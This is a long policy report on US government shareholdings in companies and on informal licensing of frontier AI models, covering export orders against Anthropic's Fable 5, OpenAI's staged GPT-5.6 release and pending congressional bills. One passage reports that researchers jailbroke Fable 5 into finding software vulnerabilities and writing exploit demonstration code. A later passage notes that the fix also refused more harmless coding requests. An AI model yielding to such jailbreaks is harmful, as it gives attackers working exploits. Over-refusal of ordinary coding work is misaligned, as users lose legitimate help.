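In July 2025, the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, the leading American producer of rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets. It mainly wanted to reduce dependence on China. In return it got a warrant and preferred stock that it could convert into ordinary shares. Together these would give it about 15 percent of the company, according to SAN. MP Materials (2025) puts the total at up to 24.5 million shares. The law firm Hogan Lovells also lists a $150 million loan and a ten-year agreement to buy the output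 of a planned magnet factory.

The Pentagon also guaranteed MP Materials a price of $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University put the market price in China at under $60 when the deal was made. At that price, the guarantee would cost taxpayers more than $50 million for every 1,000 metric tons. Because the government owned 15 percent of the company, it could expect to get back roughly 15 cents of each subsidy dollar in the value of its shares, before tax, while the other owners got 85 cents. This favoritism is written into the contract, so Congress and the public can judge whether a secure supply is worth the price. They would find it much harder to judge a hidden promise to approve a company's products quickly.

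The administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel in June 2025 on the condition that the government receive a golden share. The share brings no economic benefit and cannot be sold, according to the law firm Cravath. PublicSource reports that it gives the government control over decisions such as closing or idling plants, moving production or jobs abroad, changing the company's name or headquarters, and buying competing businesses. David Plotinsky, who used to lead the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it is not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

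Trump or his designee holds the US Steel veto during his presidency, and the Commerce and Treasury departments hold it afterward, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) delegated the veto to a Commerce under secretary and appointed David Shapiro to the company's board. Shapiro is apparently the same lawyer who had pressed Intel three months earlier.

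The people involved disagree about how the veto has affected US Steel. In September 2025, the company planned to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois, then reversed the decision. The White House told Transport Topics that it had blocked the plan by threatening to use the golden share. The company's chief executive, David Burritt, later denied that Trump had vetoed the plan (CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). In June 2026, Lutnick said that the share had affected the company's decisions "a little bit" and described the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out" (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*).

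The White House's account is evidence of interference, because a threat can change a decision without a formal veto. That influence would be useful if the government used it to stop a dangerous AI model. But Granite City also shows that a veto justified by national security can be used to save local jobs. A government with a similar stake in an AI developer might press it to keep a data center open in a politically important state.

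There is less evidence of favoritism toward US Steel. Burritt called Trump's steel tariffs a "game changer", but they protect other American steelmakers too. In November 2025, Trump gave coke plants, which make fuel for blast furnaces, two more years to meet a pollution rule. The exemption covered US Steel's plant at Clairton, Pennsylvania, and plants owned by its rival Cleveland-Cliffs. The golden share may still affect competition, since it has complicated union negotiations at both companies, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026).

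### A regulator paid for saying yes

In August 2025, the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in exchange for export licenses. This gave the government a more direct conflict of interest than owning shares would, because it receives the money only if it approves the exports. Approving $1 billion of sales, for example, would bring in $150 million.

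In December 2025, the rate became 25 percent for Nvidia's H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, the chip covered by the first deal, so the government relaxed its controls and raised its rate at the same time. Money may not have driven the decision, since Huang had argued for months that a ban would only help Chinese chipmakers, and some officials agreed. But it is hard to tell whether a security rule protects security when officials can waive it for a fee. Lawyers also questioned the arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

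A president with enough regulatory power can interfere in a company even if the government owns no shares in it. Trump called Nvidia's board this fall to press for Huang's reinstatement as chief executive, Tom's Hardware reports, although the government has no stake in the company. The Pentagon likewise labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk without owning any of it. Opponents of public stakes therefore cannot attribute all political interference to ownership. Owning shares does, however, give the government a financial motive to interfere and a respectable reason to contact the company.

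### What did the rescues of General Motors and AIG show?

After the financial crisis, the U.S. government tried to act as a temporary owner. It put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60 percent of the company, and lost about $10 billion when it sold the shares, according to Liedtke. It aimed to save jobs and suppliers, not to make a profit or run a carmaker. The Obama administration promised to stay out of daily management, but politicians still intervened. In 2009 Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee overseeing the rescue fund, persuaded GM to delay closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district.

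The US government took a stake of almost 80 percent in the insurer AIG in 2008 and later held 92 percent. Its support for the company peaked at about $182 billion. It sold its last shares in December 2012 and reported an overall gain of $22.7 billion. At first, three independent trustees held and voted the shares, so the Federal Reserve officials who had lent AIG money did not control them. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve still made the decisions about the rescue.

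The clearest favoritism was in tax. A company can normally use past losses to reduce future taxes, but Congress limits this after a large change of ownership. GM had about $45 billion in past losses. In 2011 J. Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen criticized a series of notices in which the Treasury exempted companies it had rescued, including GM and AIG, from this limit. The exemption let GM keep its tax deductions when the government sold its GM shares, which raised the value of the government's own stake. Competitors such as Ford got no similar exemption.

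The evidence that government ownership softens safety enforcement is weaker. The federal auto safety agency declined to investigate GM's faulty ignition switches in 2007, before the government rescued the company, and again in 2010, while the government owned shares. The Transportation Department's inspector general later blamed poor data analysis and weak supervision at the agency. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, two months after the government sold its last shares, and the defect eventually led to compensation for 124 deaths. The timing looked suspicious, and the government's shares may have mattered in 2010, but they cannot explain the 2007 decision.

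### China's special shares and the Gulf investors

China uses small stakes to gain control over companies. In 2021, a company backed by a state internet fund bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and developed TikTok. The buyer also got to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. China's internet regulator, which censors online content, helped set up the fund, so the subsidiary's part-owner is closely tied to its regulator. State investors have bought similar stakes in units of Weibo and Alibaba.

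A 1 percent stake would pay the Chinese state little in dividends, so income clearly wasn't the motive. A state-appointed director can see company plans early and object before the company carries them out. It is hard to measure how much this adds to censorship, because Chinese officials can order a company to remove content without owning shares in it. The size of an American golden share would likewise reveal little about the government's influence if the share came with a board seat and the government also regulated the company.

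Gulf investors in American AI have mostly appeared to seek returns and access to technology. Neither the Emirati group that joined OpenAI's latest round nor Humain, the Saudi investor in xAI, has published any special governance rights. Nobody has publicly documented interference in OpenAI's or xAI's models. The Emirati and Saudi governments do not decide when American models are released, but they control sites and electricity that the developers want for data centers.

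Even with non-voting shares, a foreign state could gain influence by offering to invest again. In a 2025 memo to staff, Dario Amodei defended seeking Gulf money for Anthropic but worried that the hope of future investment would make the company less willing to refuse a request. The US government, unlike a Gulf fund, could pressure a developer as its regulator and would not need to promise more money.

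### What have researchers measured?

Regulators seem to punish public bodies less often than private companies. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared thousands of publicly and privately owned facilities under the same American environmental laws, adjusting for other differences between them. It used records for power plants and hospitals from 2000 to 2011 and for water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, but public violators were 20 percent less likely to be fined. Public water utilities that broke drinking water rules were only 3 percent less likely to face formal enforcement.

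These results support the concern about softer enforcement, but a 5 percent stake would have a smaller effect. Cities and counties owned most of the public facilities outright, so local taxpayers or customers would have paid the fines. If the federal government fined OpenAI $100 million, it would bear only about $5 million of the loss through its shares. The public facilities also had local politicians to defend them, and giving shares to the federal government would not automatically win OpenAI similar support.

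European telephone companies are a closer comparison to the AI proposals because governments owned only part of some of them. Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman (2006) studied 15 European Union countries from 1997 to 2003. New phone companies had to pay the old national company to complete their calls, at rates the regulator approved. The more of the old company the state owned, the higher these rates tended to be, which favored the old company over its competitors. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government.

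The countries differed in other ways that might have affected the rates, so the study cannot fully isolate the effect of ownership, but it describes the danger well. An AI regulator could favor a partly public developer without ignoring any safety violations, for example by setting testing rules that only large companies could afford to meet. The study's result on independence gives some reason to think good institutions can reduce the problem.

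### Which safeguards would help?

The United States currently has few safeguards for government shareholdings. According to Asianet Newsable, the government's stakes are spread across at least four agencies, with 17 stakes in the Commerce Department, and no agency keeps a complete list. Today's deals have neither the special inspector general nor the dedicated congressional oversight that the rescues after 2008 had. SAN notes that the government planned to sell its shares in the companies it rescued, whereas the Intel and MP Materials deals have no exit plan. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, recommends that states separate their roles as owner and regulator.

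| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A separate trust or agency holds the shares | One official managing the shares and reviewing models | A president giving instructions to both |
| The same percentage of every large developer | Favoring one of them over another | Leniency toward all of them, or barriers against newcomers |
| Non-voting shares and a low ceiling on holdings | Control through votes | Pressure by phone |
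| A fixed schedule for selling the shares | Indefinite ownership, and sales timed around safety decisions | Conflicts before the last sale |
| A public list of stakes, an inspector general and a log of contacts | Hidden stakes and unrecorded favors | Favors that officials grant openly |
| A ban on officials owning AI shares | Personal profit from official decisions | Loyalty to the public's investment |
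| Published reasons for each safety decision | Unexplained differences between companies | Plausible excuses |

The ban would need to cover the president. Federal law already stops most executive officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, but it exempts the president and vice president. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says Trump's children manage the assets in a trust.

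Court review would work better against harsh decisions than against lenient ones. A developer could sue if the government blocked its model, but it would have no reason to challenge an easy approval, and its competitors might struggle to prove that the approval harmed them. An inspector general could examine lenient decisions without waiting for a lawsuit.

Separating the owner from the regulator has become harder since *Trump v. Slaughter*. Putting the two roles in different agencies will not make them independent if the president can fire the heads of both. Norway still benefits from dividing the roles between ministries. In 2022 it moved its 67 percent stake in the oil company Equinor from the oil ministry to the trade ministry, so the minister responsible for oil policy no longer managed the shares. Congress could make a similar division. To further reduce the temptation to let the investment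 influence regulation, it could require the agency holding the AI shares to exchange them gradually for a broad index fund. Delaying a model's release would then have little effect on the public's investment, but the public would also give up most of the extra gains it would receive if AI companies succeeded.

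## Does the United States already license frontier models in practice?

The US government can already hold back a frontier model without owning a stake in its developer. No statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit access to one of its models to about 20 customers. Critics on the left and the right call this de facto licensing, meaning that developers in practice wait for official approval. The administration says it neither requires nor grants permission.

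### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic imposed the year's first restriction on itself. In April it offered a new model, Mythos, only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their cyber defenses before a wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. No law required this, and the government had not threatened to punish a general release.

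Officials then began asking to see models before release, and in May several large technology companies agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, examine theirs. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials were not blocking any releases. Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject that month. Under the draft described in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, developers could have given the government access up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing because he did not want to slow innovation.

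The order he signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, reduced the period to 30 days. It sets up this procedure:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
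3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause only stops agencies from using the order as their authority for a license, though a White House official later described it as a ban on mandatory licensing. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

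### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

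On June 12 Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. A willful violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the order, can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for all users, including Americans.

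Officials may have tried persuasion first. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* describes calls in which they urged the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei reportedly asked for more time and information, and the order followed soon after. This account is a second-hand summary of press reports, but if accurate, it is the most direct evidence that refusing a voluntary request can lead to a compulsory order. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official attributed the controls to Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

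Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also said in an open letter that the threat was overstated.

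On June 26 Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported, and on June 30 it withdrew the license requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refused more harmless coding requests. According to Lutnick's letter of June 30, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic's work with officials on its next model is therefore voluntary only in a limited sense, because the company could lose access to foreign customers if it stopped.

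### Was the export order legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. This is legally difficult because Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. A foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but not the model's weights or code.

In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites these opinions and a bill in Congress that would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

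Commerce could answer that foreign rivals can copy a model through distillation, in which they train their own model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this answer weak because of how the rules treat ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

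The order was also much broader than the regulation it cited, which concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including the Canadian staff of Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. An order of doubtful legality can still be effective, because a developer loses business every day its model is offline and may prefer negotiating to waiting for a judge. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute that usually governs court review of agencies. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it misjudged the evidence.

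### How OpenAI came to delay GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick also wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The government used no legal authority to delay the release.

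OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. It gave the government the customers' names, and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release came on July 9, 13 days after the limited one. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

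A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was legally correct about GPT-5.6. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes a post from a week earlier in which Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

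OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it would have risked an order like Anthropic's, because officials had intervened over what a source called the model's "Mythos-like" capability. That risk only partly explains OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had begun showing officials the model before the June 12 order and knew it might have to stage the release. It had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

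### The August framework and the September accord

In early August the administration finished the framework required by the June order and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. People briefed on the meetings described its contents in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.

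During a review of up to 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and employees would have limited access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that this limit applies to the developer's own staff. If so, the company would lose up to a month of using its best model for its own work. The limit would also address a gap in oversight, since developers can use unreleased models internally with little outside supervision.

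Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. This is strange for a safety measure, because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 the same evening, but no developer can recall a model from other people's computers. The exemption avoids burdening companies that are trying to catch up with the leaders, but some open-model developers told Nolan they feared losing customers to closed models that appear to have government approval.

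There is no publicly known penalty for staying out of the framework. OpenAI submitted its next major model, Astra, and Altman called the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, and the law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A company that missed these dates would break a promise to the president but would not violate a statute. The December measures also resemble a license less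 than the reviews do, because they concern how a company supervises itself and do not require an official's approval before a release.

### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that it does. Its article, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concedes that no single step created a licensing system. The argument depends on how the steps work together:

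1. Commerce showed that it could take a leading model off the market without new legislation.
2. Other developers could see that the same might happen to them.
3. OpenAI then accepted limits that it did not want and waited for officials before its general release.
4. The unpublished framework lets the administration set standards, help choose the first users and influence release dates.
5. A developer that expects to suffer for refusing is not really volunteering.
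6. The president therefore has the practical equivalent of a licensing power that Congress never granted.

People who disagree about regulation describe the arrangement in similar terms. Adam Thierer of R Street, which favors light regulation, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, calls it "informal" licensing without consistent rules.

An ordinary license, such as approval to sell a new drug, comes with a duty to apply, published criteria, a deadline for the decision, reasons for any refusal and a way to appeal. Only the duty to apply makes it a license. The other four protect the applicant and let the public check the decision.

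| | Export order against Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | Yes, before giving any foreign national access | No legal duty | No legal duty |
| Published criteria | None specific to AI models | None | None; the test is classified |
| Deadline | None in the letter; export rules normally allow 90 days | None known | Up to 30 days of government access |
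| Reasons | Statutes cited, but no specific danger | Security concerns, in general terms | No duty to publish any |
| Appeal | Within Commerce, or a narrow court challenge | None | None known |

The export order was a license requirement in the ordinary legal sense, although it covered only two models and lasted 18 days. Normal export procedure gives applicants some protection. Commerce must usually decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, explain an intended refusal, and allow an appeal to the under secretary who heads its export bureau. But 90 days is a long time to keep a new model off the market, and Anthropic got the order lifted much sooner by negotiating.

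On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he had used, whether he had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A separate letter ended the controls 12 days later but contained no criteria for reimposing them. According to S&P Global, the export bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

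In the other two cases, developers have no legal duty to apply, so these count as licensing only if developers believe that refusing would bring an order or some other punishment. The evidence for this is good for Anthropic, which has a written warning from Commerce, and weaker for OpenAI and Google, which have never publicly refused a request. If a developer released a covered model without a review and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence that the system is voluntary. The public might never learn of it, though, because neither the companies nor the government has to disclose whether a review took place.

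The think tank's claim that the president has sole control over the release of powerful models goes too far. Open models are exempt, many smaller developers are apparently outside the framework, and none of these episodes ended in a permanent refusal. The term "de facto licensing" fits the few companies that build the strongest closed models, at least when officials are worried about one of them.

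The think tank's worry about abuse applies however many companies are covered. An administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or delay one company's model to help a competitor. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened. But the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a party or company that lost out would have little legal recourse. The administration's legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts also makes it harder to trust that the export order was only about security.

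### The case for speed, secrecy and voluntary terms

The administration's strongest argument is that it had to act quickly. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, whereas a new regulation usually takes months and Congress had passed no law on the subject. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers could have used those months to break into hospitals and banks. The Center for American Progress accepts that action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute. Urgency explains why Commerce acted before giving detailed reasons, but not why it still had not published a standard when it lifted the order 18 days later.

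Some secrecy is also reasonable, because a published list of test tasks would help hostile states learn what American models can do and would let developers train their models to pass. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the motive for withholding the framework is unclear. The Food and Drug Administration publishes its procedures while protecting drug companies' trade secrets, and the White House could likewise disclose who reviews a model and how a developer can object.

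Voluntary terms let officials change the tests as models improve, without returning to Congress. They may also make companies more willing to share unfinished work and fix problems early. Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive" after the GPT-5.6 talks, which is some evidence that the reviews are useful. However, he had good reason to be polite, since the officials would also see his next model.

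The disadvantage is that each company can end up with different terms, and its customers have no say in them. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Until that exists, Spencer Fane advises businesses that depend on AI to plan in their contracts for the government suddenly withdrawing a model, and to consider requiring their supplier to show it has a substitute ready.

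## What would a licensing law require, and who could refuse a model?

OpenAI asked Congress for a licensing law in May 2023, when Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. He proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. That September the two senators published an outline for a law that included a licensing body.

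By May 2025 Altman was arguing the opposite, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for governing frontier AI would instead strengthen CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, so that it could evaluate the most capable models. A commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the most important requirements depend on preparations the blueprint does not mention.

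### Two bills, two drafts and an essay

Two bills with published texts are before Congress. Senators are negotiating a third, Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and Amodei published principles for legislation on November 30. The two published bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them. Democrats will then take control of the House and the Senate, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to improve the chances of a law.

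The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced by U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025, would cover anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The developer would have to join a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over whatever the department requests for it, which can include the code, training data and weights. Releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that complied could release a model however badly it did in testing.

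Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) still calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because of the fines, and predicts that active regulation would follow. The bill would require the department to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, to Congress within 360 days.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is much more detailed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it this summer. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and then adds duties as companies get bigger:

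- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's risks by the day of release, and tell Commerce about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the past three years, must also register with Commerce, publish its safety procedures and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, must also hire a verification organization that Commerce has licensed. This organization judges whether the company's precautions are adequate and reports at least every six months.

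The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model, whatever the size of its developer, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An emergency order would work like this:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
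2. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order.
3. To keep the model suspended, the secretary issues a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. If the provisional order lapsed without a final one, courts apparently could never review it on other grounds.

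The Senate negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They have not published the bill's text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could also block certain releases, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The senators disagree about who should test the models. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts.

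Anthropic's draft would make a model harder to stop than the House bill would. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators registered with Commerce would examine each company periodically and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. The harm would have to be as large as in the House bill and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

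Safety advocates attacked the draft after it leaked in October. They said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company known for safety as suddenly on the defensive. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

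Six weeks later, Amodei's (2026) essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further than his company's draft. It proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the pace of progress. Under the proposal, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes it, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds, and developers could not train or deploy a model above one unless their safety measures had improved to match.

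Under the speed limit, for the first 60 to 90 days a company could not use a much more capable new model internally to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| Proposal | Developers covered | What triggers review | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
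| S. 2938 | Anyone with a model above 10^26 operations | Development and release | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | None in the bill |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, with more duties for bigger companies | Annual audits, six-monthly reports, incidents | Private auditors, licensed ones for the biggest companies | Commerce secretary | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court |
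| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Release; details unpublished | In dispute | The government, on terms still under negotiation | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Periodic evaluation | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Presumably a higher court |
| Amodei's essay | Frontier companies | Training, internal use and release | Agencies or licensed third parties | Regulators | Not specified |

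### Which of these is an operating license?

A developer that needs an operating license has to wait until officials act, whereas one subject only to a power to block can go ahead unless they do. An understaffed agency would therefore delay models under a licensing requirement and miss dangerous ones under a power to block.

By this test, Amodei's capability thresholds come closest to an operating license, because a model above a threshold would stay off the market until the developer had shown that it was safer. It is unclear whether the agency would have to approve each model in advance, since he has not published a legal text. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted rigorous testing for AI, as for "cars, airplanes, or drugs". That comparison leaves the question open, because aircraft designs and new drugs need federal approval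 before sale, while American carmakers certify their own cars and the government orders recalls afterward.

S. 2938 resembles a licensing law because it makes cooperation a condition of release, but the Energy Department could not refuse a developer that cooperates. The FRONTIER Act licenses the auditors of the biggest companies. It also requires large developers to register and pay a fee before they develop or operate a frontier model, but Commerce cannot reject a complete registration. Its emergency orders can block a model, and so can a judge's order under Anthropic's draft, which registers evaluators but does not license them. The reported Senate terms also describe a power to block, though the final text could require approval in advance.

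### One company under five sets of rules

Suppose Pellworth, a fictional startup, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It earns $80 million a year and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research.

S. 2938 would cover Pellworth because of the model alone. If Pellworth released the model without joining the testing program, it would face a fine of at least $365 million a year, more than four times its revenue.

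Under the FRONTIER Act, Pellworth would count as a large developer because in the last year alone it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent more than $1 billion. It would have to register, publish its safety procedures and pay for a yearly audit, but the auditor would not need a license. Pellworth falls short of both thresholds for a very large developer, which are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years.

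The bill puts a company in the large tier only if it meets both financial tests, which leaves a gap. If Pellworth stopped selling products and lived on investors' money, its three-year revenue would eventually fall below $50 million and it would leave the large tier, however much it spent on research. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever cofounded in 2024, announced a similar plan to offer no products before superintelligence. The commerce secretary could still issue an emergency order against such a company, but the company would not have to send Commerce quarterly summaries of the risks of its internal models, so officials would be less likely to notice a problem.

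Anthropic's draft avoids the gap by joining its two financial tests with "or". Its rules come from a framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Pellworth would be exempt if it had to meet both tests, because its revenue is far too low. But it meets the research test, so the rules would apply if its model counts as very large.

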